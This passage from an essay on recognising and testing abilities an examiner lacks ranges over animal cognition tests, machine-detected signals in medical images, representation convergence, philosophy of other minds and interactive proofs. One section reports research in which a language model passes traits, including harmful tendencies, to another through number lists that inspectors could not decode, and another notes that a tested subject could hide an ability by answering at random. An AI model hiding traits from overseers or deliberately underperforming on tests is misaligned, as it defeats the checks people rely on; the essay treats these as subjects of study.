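The mirror test has a similar history. A researcher marks an animal in a place it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to investigate the mark on its own body. Elephants failed the test in a 1989 study, but the mirror was much smaller than an elephant and out of their reach. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about 2.5 metres square, which they could touch and look behind. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head with her trunk. She ignored an invisible mark on the other side of her head, which the researchers had added to check whether she was reacting to the feel or smell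 of the paint.

The other two elephants did not touch their marks. They may have failed to recognise themselves, or they may not have cared, since elephants often cover themselves with mud and dust. Whether an animal cares about the mark can determine the result, as studies of the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, show. In 2022 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that all 14 newly tested fish scraped their throats after seeing in a mirror that they had a brown mark there, which looked rather like a parasite. Blue and green marks produced no scraping, so an examiner who used only blue would have concluded that the species cannot pass the test.

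Dogs do not pass the visual test, but they learn about each other mainly by smell. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz let 36 dogs sniff canisters containing their own urine, their own urine with an added odour, or other dogs' urine. The dogs sniffed their own scent for longer when she had altered it. In a second experiment, they also sniffed the altered scent for longer than the added odour alone, so novelty could not fully explain their interest.

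Gordon Gallup, who invented the mirror test, and James Anderson objected that this is not self-recognition. A dog might notice that a very familiar smell has changed without realising the smell is its own. The objection is a good one, since Happy had to use the mirror to locate something on her own body, whereas Horowitz's dogs only had to notice a difference. Beck's redesign is more convincing, because he changed how the gibbons grasped the strings but not the choice they had to make between them. An examiner who keeps altering a test until the animal passes may end up testing something easier.

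Animals can also understand a task but lose interest in it. De Waal tested two young chimpanzees on telling objects apart by touch. They got 10 or 20 trials right and then wanted to play with him and tickle him. Monkeys would do 100 or 200 trials correctly, so the chimpanzees' overall results were worse, although there was no such gap in the first 20 trials.

Sometimes the animal instead outdoes the examiner. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto, saw the numbers one to nine scattered over a screen for a fifth of a second. After boxes covered them, he could usually tap their positions in the right order. De Waal managed only five numbers and had to look for longer. He says that people whom scientists trained to match Ayumu also stopped at five. The experimenters didn't need Ayumu's memory to mark his answers, because the computer had stored the positions.

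Even a correct description of what an animal does may not show which ability it is using. Voudouris, of a Cambridge programme that studies AI with methods from animal psychology, retells a Victorian account of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch with a paw. The cat may have understood latches, copied people, or learned by trial and error. If it understood latches, it should also manage a slightly different door. If it had learned by trial and error, it would probably fail, and if it had come to associate the trick with the door's colour, it might fail even if the door were only repainted. Experimenters can try these variations because they know about doors. It would be harder to think of the right variation for a skill that depended on sensing magnetic fields.

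### Signals that machines found and people had missed

Machines have already used information that experts did not know was there. In a well-known early case from 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 284,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors could not do this and had no reason to think it was possible.

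In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Given chest X-rays of two patients, one from a particular racial group and one from outside it, the networks ranked the first as more likely to belong to that group between 91% and 99% of the time. Radiologists cannot see race in such images. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as body mass and breast density, but these predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that people could hardly tell they were X-rays.

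Follow-up research has explained these two results to different degrees. William Lotter found in 2024 that the way hospitals take and process chest X-rays influences the predictions, so some of the signal may come from the equipment and its settings. Parsa Delavari and colleagues had more success with the eye photographs in 2023. They looked at which parts of the images a network relied on, listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, and tested them on new photographs. Five held up, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men. The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these signs. The ophthalmologists had performed at chance level before the training and did significantly better after it.

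In the study of image classifiers that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues fooled a classifier with invisible alterations to photographs, then relabelled each altered photograph with the classifier's mistake. A picture of a dog, for example, might carry the label "cat". To a person, the collection looked like thousands of pictures with nonsensical labels. A new classifier trained only on this collection still identified 63% of ordinary, unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like to a classifier.

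Researchers still dispute how far this result extends. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some alterations fool a classifier, yet a new classifier trained on them learns nothing from them, which suggests that they simply exploit defects. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the invisible features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, for example without labels. People may also perceive these features to some extent. In another 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

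One language model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to that trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce long lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a "student" model on what was left. The training raised the share of times the student named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

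Neither people nor other AI systems that inspected the data could find the trait in it. The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student did not come from the same original network. The lists therefore shift a network towards the teacher's habits only if it is already built very like the teacher, and do not contain a message about owls that any clever reader could decode. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the effect to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

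In each case, people noticed the signal because they already had the right answers from another source. Medical records gave the patients' sex, and the patients had reported their own race. People had labelled the ordinary photographs, and Cloud's team had itself chosen the owls. If hospitals had never recorded race, the X-rays would have contained the same information, but nobody would have known that a machine could extract it. The networks may be able to predict other facts about patients that no hospital has recorded.

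These abilities are narrow, and none of them shows general intelligence. But they do show that a machine can have an umwelt different from ours without exotic sensors, since the network and the radiologist examine the same X-ray.

### Four ways to be out of reach

An examiner may be unable to perceive something because she lacks the sense for it. For example, she cannot feel the magnetic field that guides a migrating bird. Instruments largely solve this problem. In the 1960s Wolfgang Wiltschko used coils to turn the magnetic field around caged robins, and the direction they tried to fly turned with it. He could study their magnetic sense without having one himself because he could control the field and record which way the birds headed.

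The examiner can see every part of the X-ray image that the network receives but still misses the feature, so a better screen would not help her. Independent labels can reveal that the feature exists, and training may then teach people to see it, as it did with the eye photographs. Nobody has yet managed to teach people to recognise race in X-rays.

She may also lack the concept. Nagel points out that transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. A medieval scholar could have read a correct proof about them and had no idea what it was about. Cantor's readers learned the concept, but Nagel thinks there may also be facts that human minds could never represent, however long the species lasted, because we are not built to form the necessary concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability*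 raises the same possibility for distinctions inside a language model. If there are such concepts, instruments and teaching would not be enough for us to understand them.

Lastly, the behaviour may happen on a scale of time or size that people cannot easily observe. According to Uexküll, the Zoological Institute in Rostock kept ticks alive that had gone eighteen years without food. A visitor who watched one for a decade would have seen no behaviour. At the other extreme, he put the shortest moment a person can distinguish at one-eighteenth of a second, and believed that this length differs between animals. People can speed up or slow down recordings, but this helps less when a process has so many parts that nobody could review them all, even at a comfortable speed.

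Humans can be unable to perceive an ability for several of these reasons at once. Bat calls are too high for human ears, and during the final approach to an insect they also come too fast for a person to follow one by one. Griffin's detector made the calls audible, but researchers needed slowed-down recordings to study their timing.

### One picture of the world or many

How often examiners will meet these obstacles depends partly on whether capable systems come to represent the world in the same way. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that a brain or network uses to encode something, such as a picture of a dog. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that different AI models' representations are converging as the models improve. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this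 view, a photograph and a sentence are like two shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either will come to represent that world.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, although they had learned from text alone. The highest score was about 16%, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Two unrelated models would average about 0.1, so this is far above chance, but most of the ten still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

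They gave three reasons to expect convergence:

1. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so systems that do more have fewer options.
2. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
3. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

Later evidence from text models fits the hypothesis well. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the internal codes of one text model into those of another without any matching examples. This works only if the two models arrange meanings in much the same pattern.

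Bosch and colleagues agree that many networks resemble each other and the human brain, but explain the resemblance differently. Under their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals, resources and surroundings, so two systems will be alike only where these overlap. Current networks learn from photographs that people took and categories that people named, and engineers often based their designs on ideas about the brain. By this account, the researchers who found convergence had compared systems that all have something close to a human umwelt.

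The main evidence for this view is that differences between systems follow a pattern. Mantis shrimps, for example, have sixteen types of light receptor while people have three, and bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. Many such differences between animals are useful. Most conventionally trained vision networks recognise objects more by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues argue that if all systems were converging on one best representation, the remaining differences should look like random error. They add that networks which perform better do not always match brains better.

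The Platonic hypothesis predicts the growing match between vision and language models, but it doesn't explain well why the mantis shrimp's eye is so different from ours and still works so well. The umwelt hypothesis explains both, but partly because it is so flexible. Once we know whether two systems are alike, we can nearly always find a shared constraint to explain the similarity or an unshared one to explain the difference. A real test would require predicting whether the systems will be alike before comparing them.

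The animals are also weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues than they seem. The Platonic hypothesis concerns systems that become very capable and take on many tasks, which a mantis shrimp does not. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations, because its other constraints would remain. They accept that an enormous model might one day contain every umwelt at once, but think it would need some way to select the part relevant to a given creature. Nobody has tested either idea. It would be informative to train increasingly capable models on data far from human life, such as echoes or smells, and measure whether they became more or less like existing models. Bosch and colleagues call for broader comparisons of this sort.

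For now, the evidence best supports partial overlap. Even Huh and colleagues expect full convergence only where systems have access to the same information. Text cannot fully convey the experience of seeing a total eclipse, for example, and a photograph cannot express a belief in free speech. A machine with sensors unlike any of ours would have information we lack, so the Platonic hypothesis would not guarantee that we could understand how the machine used it.

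The two views nevertheless imply different ways of examining an unfamiliar machine. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, an examiner can expect to find counterparts of many of her own concepts in the machine, and more of them the more capable it is. Translation of the kind that Jha and colleagues achieved might then work on a system that had never seen human data. If the umwelt hypothesis is right, she should test the machine where its world overlaps with hers. Bosch and colleagues suggest solid obstacles as one such overlap, because echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all reveal them despite providing very different information. An obstacle course might therefore be a fair test for a machine that could not read questions, though its performance would reveal little about what it could do in the rest of its world.

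A network may encode dogs just as we do and have no way to act on the information, so a shared representation doesn't prove ability. A network can also have an ability while representing its inputs strangely, as Neel Nanda's network did with clock arithmetic.

Biologists had a version of this dispute long before anyone compared neural networks. In a 2021 book, extracted in Literary Hub, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum considers whether intelligence is one general capacity or a collection of skills for particular problems. If it is general, intelligent aliens should be intelligent in much the same way as us. If it consists of separate skills, their intelligence might rest on experiences so foreign to ours that neither side could recognise the other's. He thinks this is probably a false choice. Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both make tools, though their last common ancestor lived 320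 million years ago, so evolution has produced problem-solving intelligence more than once and for different purposes.

Kershenbaum also argues that one component, the ability to learn which actions lead to which outcomes, must be universal. Dogs, fish and bees all have it, and bees have learned to push a ball into a goal for sugar. An examiner can look for this ability even in a creature that perceives the world differently, by changing what follows from an action and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. But the bee experiment worked because the researchers could see the ball and knew that bees want sugar. If a machine's actions and goals were both outside the examiner's umwelt, she would not know what to change or where to look for the effect.

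## Could a general intelligence be impossible for humans to recognise?

Someone might go further than Kershenbaum and claim that people could never recognise some general intelligences, however long they looked and whatever instruments they used. A pessimist of this kind could argue as follows:

1. To recognise a mind, an observer has to interpret what it does, for example as speech or as an attempt to get something.
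2. Interpretation requires shared concepts, or at least a shared world that both sides can sense and act on.
3. Some possible general intelligence would share neither with humans.
4. Humans could therefore never recognise it.

The claim that a general intelligence could be impossible for humans to recognise is very strong, because it requires a barrier that no amount of work would remove. Bat sonar baffled people for more than a century, but they eventually worked it out.

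### Wittgenstein's lion

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Philosophers disagree about what this remark means, though it seems to support the pessimist. *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) describes several readings. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take Wittgenstein to mean that lions live so differently from us that no noise they made would count as speech. Hanjo Glock takes him to mean that we could never learn a lion's language.

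Schroeder argues that the remark is about the lion's behaviour, not its language. In an earlier draft, Wittgenstein added that this behaviour is what makes the lion an enigma to us. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. If he announced in English that he was about to do this, we would understand every word and find him just as strange. Wittgenstein said something similar about people: a traveller can master the language of a foreign country and still not understand its inhabitants.

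That traveller does not doubt that the inhabitants have minds. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, reads Wittgenstein as optimistic about knowing other minds but pessimistic about understanding other people. Wittgenstein's lion therefore gives little support to the view that we could fail to recognise a mind. Similarly, an examiner might be sure that a machine can plan without knowing why it pursues its goals.

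Recognition can also come long before interpretation. Archaeologists identified the marks on clay tablets from Crete as writing about fifty years before Michael Ventris deciphered the script, Linear B, in 1952. Knowing that people had made the tablets helped them, but the example still shows that the pessimist's first step is too strong unless "interpret" includes very rough guesses, such as "somebody made these marks to record something".

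### Davidson on what we could never interpret

Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) considers languages that nobody could translate into ours. Davidson suggests that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that it is not speech. He believes this, but admits that it sounds like a decree when stated baldly, so he tries to support it by looking at how interpretation works.

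Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A ketch and a yawl are similar two-masted boats, so he may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, a different use of the word is more likely. We work out what he believes and what he means together, using each as evidence for the other.

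With a complete stranger, we know neither what she believes nor what her words mean. Davidson thinks we can begin only by assuming that she is right about most things, and by matching the sentences she accepts to the circumstances in which she accepts them. He calls this assumption *charity* and says it is a condition of interpreting anyone. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

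One possible way round this is a go-between. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. A Saturnian could then tell us that the Plutonians are talking. Davidson replies that we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. That doubt seems answerable, because we could check the Saturnian's reports. If it told us every week where the Plutonians had agreed to meet, and they always turned up there, we would have good reason to believe it. But we would also have begun to interpret the Plutonians, so the example would no longer support the pessimist's case.

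Davidson's argument is a problem for the pessimist because it implies that nobody could have grounds for saying that a wholly uninterpretable system has a language. He also thinks that complex beliefs and intentions are closely tied to language, so nobody could have grounds for crediting the system with those either. The pessimist can reply that we should expect to lack such grounds if such a mind existed. Davidson is also writing about speech, and a system such as the one that steers ocean microbes might show its intelligence without speaking.

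He does accept that translation can partly fail. When we can translate most of what someone says, we can make sense of the idea that a few of their words have no equivalent in our language. A machine that talked to us sensibly about most subjects could therefore have some concepts that we lack.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel argued against Davidson's position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the dispute. Nagel imagines people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. Other adults grasp truths, for instance in mathematics, that these people never could. There might likewise be beings as far above us as we are above them, who grasp truths that we never could. Nagel thinks it would be "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what humans can conceive.

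According to Nagel, we can talk about such truths because we have very general ideas, such as the idea of something existing, that can apply to things we have no more specific concepts for. If the nine-year-olds reasoned as Davidson does, they might wrongly conclude that adults have no concepts beyond their reach.

Edward thinks Nagel has not answered Davidson, because Nagel ignores Davidson's main argument. That argument draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a foreign language to match each of its sentences with a translation in ours. For example, a theory for German must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson infers that we do not understand what it would mean for a sentence to be true but untranslatable.

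Edward then offers a better example. A child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The explanation uses only concepts that the child has, but she cannot follow it, and tests show that she will never be able to follow one this complicated. So even if Davidson is right that we could translate every truth into our language, there may be some that we could never understand.

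Nagel and Edward make a good case that some truths could be permanently beyond us. But their examples do not show that we would fail to recognise a being that knew those truths. Nine-year-olds know that adults can do things children cannot. The child at the chessboard can see who keeps winning without understanding how. The example would support the pessimist only if she did not know that anyone was playing a game.

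### A chess player that nobody notices

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes such a case after explaining what he thinks makes a pattern real. A picture might consist of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits. If each row consists of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, we can describe the whole picture much more briefly by stating that rule. For Dennett, a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

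An observer could miss a real pattern by describing it inefficiently. Suppose that random errors have reversed a quarter of the dots. If she states the rule and then lists the 225 exceptions, she needs about 10 bits for the position of each one, or 2,250 bits in total. That is far longer than the full list of dots, so she may conclude that there is no pattern. A more efficient code, based on correct dots being three times as common as reversed ones, needs only about 730 bits, plus a few for the rule. If the errors had reversed half the dots, no code would save anything on average, and the pattern would be gone.

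Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that we cannot. But he thinks a pattern must be one that some observer could pick out. On his view, it is quite possible for humans to miss a mind, though it makes little sense to talk about a mind that no possible observer could detect.

His chess player lives in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off, and every cell changes according to the same rule. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on. Otherwise it turns off or stays off. This rule is enough to produce shapes that travel across the grid, and in principle someone could assemble such shapes into a working computer that runs a chess program playing against itself.

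William Poundstone calculated that one such computer, also designed to copy itself, would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to see the whole screen would see only a hazy glow.

An observer who knew Conway's rule could predict every cell perfectly, because the whole grid is visible. But Dennett thinks she would almost certainly not notice that the configuration was playing chess unless she already suspected that one could. If she did suspect it, she could predict what would happen next by working out a good move, which is far easier than calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

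This example supports the pessimist much better than a talking lion does, because the observer has complete information and still sees no sign of a player. But it does not show that recognition is impossible, since one lucky guess would be enough.

### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a case in which it is humans who go unrecognised. Martians arrive who are so clever that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without ever supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. Nozick worried that our beliefs might then exist only from the point of view of observers who share our limitations.

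Dennett replies, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

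He then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and asks her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human overhears her and predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing but has to calculate every turn and near-collision along the way, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

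A very intelligent observer could therefore still fail to recognise another mind. Its intelligence might even make failure more likely, because the Martians can predict so well without thinking about beliefs that they don't need to look for them.

People could also be in the Martians' position. Engineers with full access to a language model can record every number inside it and recompute its next word. If they could do the same for a machine that controls ten thousand chemical valves, they would know each setting in advance, but they might not see that many different sequences of settings lead to the same result. If another observer could repeatedly predict that result from a small fraction of the data, the engineers would have strong evidence that they were missing a pattern. Some formal tests for agency use a similar idea.

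The evidence for a mind is stronger when an observer who assumes that the system has goals predicts its behaviour better than one who uses any equally simple alternative. Predictability alone is not enough, because a few simple laws predict the tides very well and nobody thinks the tides have goals.

Humans might also see goals in a system that has none. In a letter to Dennett, the computer scientist McCarthy (1986) compared interpreting a system to breaking a code. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but almost always only one of them turns a message of several lines into sensible text. McCarthy thought that, likewise, there is usually only one way to interpret a system as having beliefs and goals, and that a system produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never has an interesting interpretation of this kind.

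Dennett was not sure that there is only one correct account of what someone believes. He imagines Brown and Jones, who predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella from different accounts of her beliefs. Both might predict well in the long run, yet disagree about something as important as whether she will kill herself, and there might be no deeper fact about whose account is correct. But both accounts credit Ella with beliefs and desires, so even if Dennett is right, people could recognise that she thinks without settling what she thinks.

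### What "in principle" leaves out

The pessimist's third step requires a general intelligence whose concepts we could never grasp. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn uses the idea to argue that humans will never understand how brains produce consciousness, but his definition applies to any subject.

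He points out that a mind can notice a problem without being able to solve it. He imagines creatures that can form ideas only by copying what they perceive. They could never think of atoms, so they could never explain why matter behaves as it does. But a fairly intelligent one would know that something needed explaining, and would remain permanently puzzled. Similarly, humans might never be able to understand a machine's methods, but they would still see that it solved problems, which is all that recognition requires.

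The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can understand anything that has an explanation. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his response to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something else, he thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained, which he compares to believing in gods. He also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, as he thinks people are. If so, people could in principle acquire any concept it had.

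The second half of this argument is weak, because a theory could be inexplicable to us but explicable to something else. McGinn insists that the facts we cannot grasp are ordinary natural facts, not supernatural ones. Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that human concepts can extend to every such fact, and the quoted passage does not give one.

His argument is stronger on speed and memory, but it depends heavily on the words "in principle". Suppose a full explanation of one of a machine's decisions has a trillion steps. A person checking one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years. A computer could check the steps much faster, but then the person would know only that the computer had found no mistake.

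More memory may not be enough for understanding either. One participant says that in kindergarten he could probably have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but with no idea why he was doing it. Another replies that people can always create more memory when they need it. That is true of storage, but Edward's child already had the whole position in front of her on the board, so a notebook might not have helped much.

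Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish between what we can never know in principle and what we will never know because we lack the time, interest or resources. Only the former counts as cognitive closure. However, either limit would leave an examiner with a deadline equally unable to report whether a system is generally intelligent.

They also distinguish having a true theory from finding it intelligible. People might write down and use a correct theory that nobody could ever grasp intuitively. Suppose researchers had such a theory of a machine, and it correctly predicted which unfamiliar tasks the machine would learn. They could reasonably say they had recognised the machine's general ability.

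### Judging a mind by its effects

Many of these arguments are about understanding another mind from the inside. An optimist can avoid that problem by looking at what the mind does. A system that pursues goals in our world has to change something in it, and people can measure physical changes, with instruments if necessary. A general intelligence that pursues many goals in many environments should leave more evidence than most things do.

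In the example of Mrs Gardner's telephone call, her husband could take another road or buy the wine at a different shop and still bring home the bottle. This suggests that an observer who suspected a process of pursuing a goal could block its usual route and see whether it reached the same result another way. The observer would not need to share any of its concepts, but would have to guess roughly what the result was.

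People can see such effects without attributing them to intelligence. Beekeepers had watched bees dance in the hive long before Karl von Frisch showed, in the 1940s, that the dances indicate the direction and distance of food. According to Literary Hub's extract from Kershenbaum's book, Jane Goodall described chimpanzees making tools from sticks to get termites out of a nest only in 1960. Sticks and termites are familiar, and chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, but the discovery was a shock because people had thought that only humans used tools.

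Observers can also make the opposite mistake. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a student at Cambridge, detected radio pulses from space that repeated every 1.3 seconds. Her team half-jokingly labelled the source LGM-1, for "little green men". It was a pulsar, a type of spinning star that nobody had observed before. Astronomers learned from such cases to look hard for a natural explanation first. That is sensible, but it could lead them to mistake a real alien signal for a natural phenomenon if the two looked alike.

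Even effects that plainly serve a purpose may not come from intelligence. Leafcutter ants, another of Kershenbaum's examples, dig nests several metres deep, with chambers in which they farm a fungus. Natural selection can produce elaborate behaviour that looks planned but that no individual ant has worked out. An observer could not tell from the nest alone whether the ants would find new solutions if their circumstances changed.

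The argument from effects is weakest for a system that changes very little outside itself. Dennett's chess player, for example, doesn't move sticks or dig nests, and measuring the electricity its computer used would not reveal that it was playing chess. Effects are also hard to notice when they look like what would have happened anyway.

### Late, partial or indirect recognition

Pessimists have not shown that any general intelligence is permanently unrecognisable. Nobody can rule it out either, because we could not tell an intelligence that left no evidence from the absence of intelligence. But to stay unrecognisable, a machine that people built would need to have no detectable influence on anything we care about, or only influence that we could never distinguish from chance or natural causes, which is a lot to assume.

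A more modest pessimistic view is that recognition may come too late to be useful. The delay before Goodall discovered that chimpanzees fish for termites had little effect on their ability to do so. But a delay of even a few months in recognising a machine's general intelligence could matter a great deal if a company were deciding whether to release it.

Observers may also recognise that a system is intelligent without realising how much it can do. Someone who spotted a computer playing chess in the Game of Life might stop looking and miss that it was also proving theorems in another part of the grid. She would then badly underestimate its generality.

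Finally, people may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as an instrument, a theory that nobody understands, or a second machine that predicts the first one better than they can. We could believe the Saturnian because we could go to the meeting place and see whether the Plutonians turned up. An examiner who uses a machine as her interpreter needs predictions she can check in the same way.

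## Testing an ability the examiner does not have

Examiners can set up checks like the one on the Saturnian's reports. Someone who lacks an ability can often find out with near certainty whether someone else has it.

### The colour-blind examiner

A colour-blind man holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A friend tells him they are different colours, but he suspects she is joking. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin where she cannot see it, and swaps the balls if it lands heads. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She will be right every time if she can see the colours, but can only guess if the balls are alike.

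A guesser passes one round with probability 1/2 and *n* rounds with probability 1/2^*n*, which is about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after 20. Each correct answer is twice as likely from someone who can tell the balls apart as from a guesser, so it doubles the examiner's odds that the person has the ability. If he starts at a million to one against, 20 correct answers bring him to about even odds, and 40 bring him to about a million to one in favour.

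The test works because the examiner, who cannot see the colours, knows the right answer from what his own hands did. The coin stops his friend from learning his habits. The same method works for other senses. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe a woman who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi, and a man who tests her by filling two unmarked cups at random 50 times. Wolfgang Wiltschko similarly tested robins with a magnetic field that he controlled but could not feel.

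The examiner must not give the answer away, as Clever Hans's questioners did with their faces, so it would be safer for an assistant to make the swap behind a screen and record it.

A pass shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. She might be relying on a scratch, or on one ball being slightly larger. The examiner could test for this by repeating the game with new balls, or in the dark.

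Demanding a perfect score would be a mistake if the ability is real but unreliable. Someone who is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 rounds right. A guesser would get 18 or more right in only about one in 5,000 such tests, so a score of 18 would be strong evidence.

A guesser is as unlikely to get all 20 wrong as to get all 20 right, so a friend who got them all wrong would also reveal that she can tell the balls apart. To hide the ability, she would have to answer at random, and the examiner could not then distinguish her from someone who lacks it. The test can give overwhelming evidence that she has the ability, but if she fails, she may simply not have tried.

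### Interactive proofs

In the 1980s computer scientists turned this kind of questioning into a mathematical theory. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines an *interactive proof* as an exchange in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited computing time but can toss coins. The prover can have unlimited computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it.

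The exchange must meet two conditions. If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince the verifier with probability above 1/3. The verifier can make both kinds of error as rare as he likes by repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict.

The standard example uses graphs. A *graph* is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. If each of six people knows exactly two of the others, they might form one ring of six or two separate triangles. Both graphs have six dots and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other.

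Anyone can see this with six dots. With 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings, and a computer trying a billion a second would need 77 years to try them all. Better methods exist, but when Arora and Barak wrote, nobody knew one that was efficient for every pair of graphs.

A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. To show that they are not, it can play a version of the game with the balls, which Mathew, in *Interactive Proofs*, introduces through a colour-blind person and two apples:

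1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin.
2. He relabels its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph he started from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with his coin toss, then repeats the process.

In the six-person example, the prover could start at any dot and follow the lines. If it returns to that dot after three steps, the verifier picked the triangles. With larger graphs, the verifier may not know how the prover finds the answer, and he does not need to. If the graphs are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. It would guess correctly in all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

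The prover would always be right in this game if it could see the coin. But Arora and Barak describe a theorem showing that any interactive proof with secret coin tosses has a counterpart with public ones, which needs at most two more rounds. For graphs, the public version relies on counting. Two graphs that are not isomorphic have twice as many relabelled versions between them as two that are, provided neither has any symmetries. The verifier sets a random target, which the prover can see but could not have predicted, and asks for a version that hits it. The prover can do this more often when there are more versions.

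### What a weak checker can verify

In 1990 Adi Shamir completed the central theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, which equates two classes of yes-or-no questions. IP contains the questions for which an interactive proof can convince a verifier with limited time that the answer is yes. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

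A verifier with little time can check answers that he could never work out himself. For example, he could check whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 60 turns, with ten possible moves at each, without going through all 10^60 ways to play it.

The method forces a prover who lies about a huge total to keep lying until one of the lies is easy to check. Take the formula 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. Suppose the prover claims it is 10.

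1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 7*x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a false formula, such as 8*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 5. The false formula gives 41, where the true one gives 36. The prover now has to defend 41.
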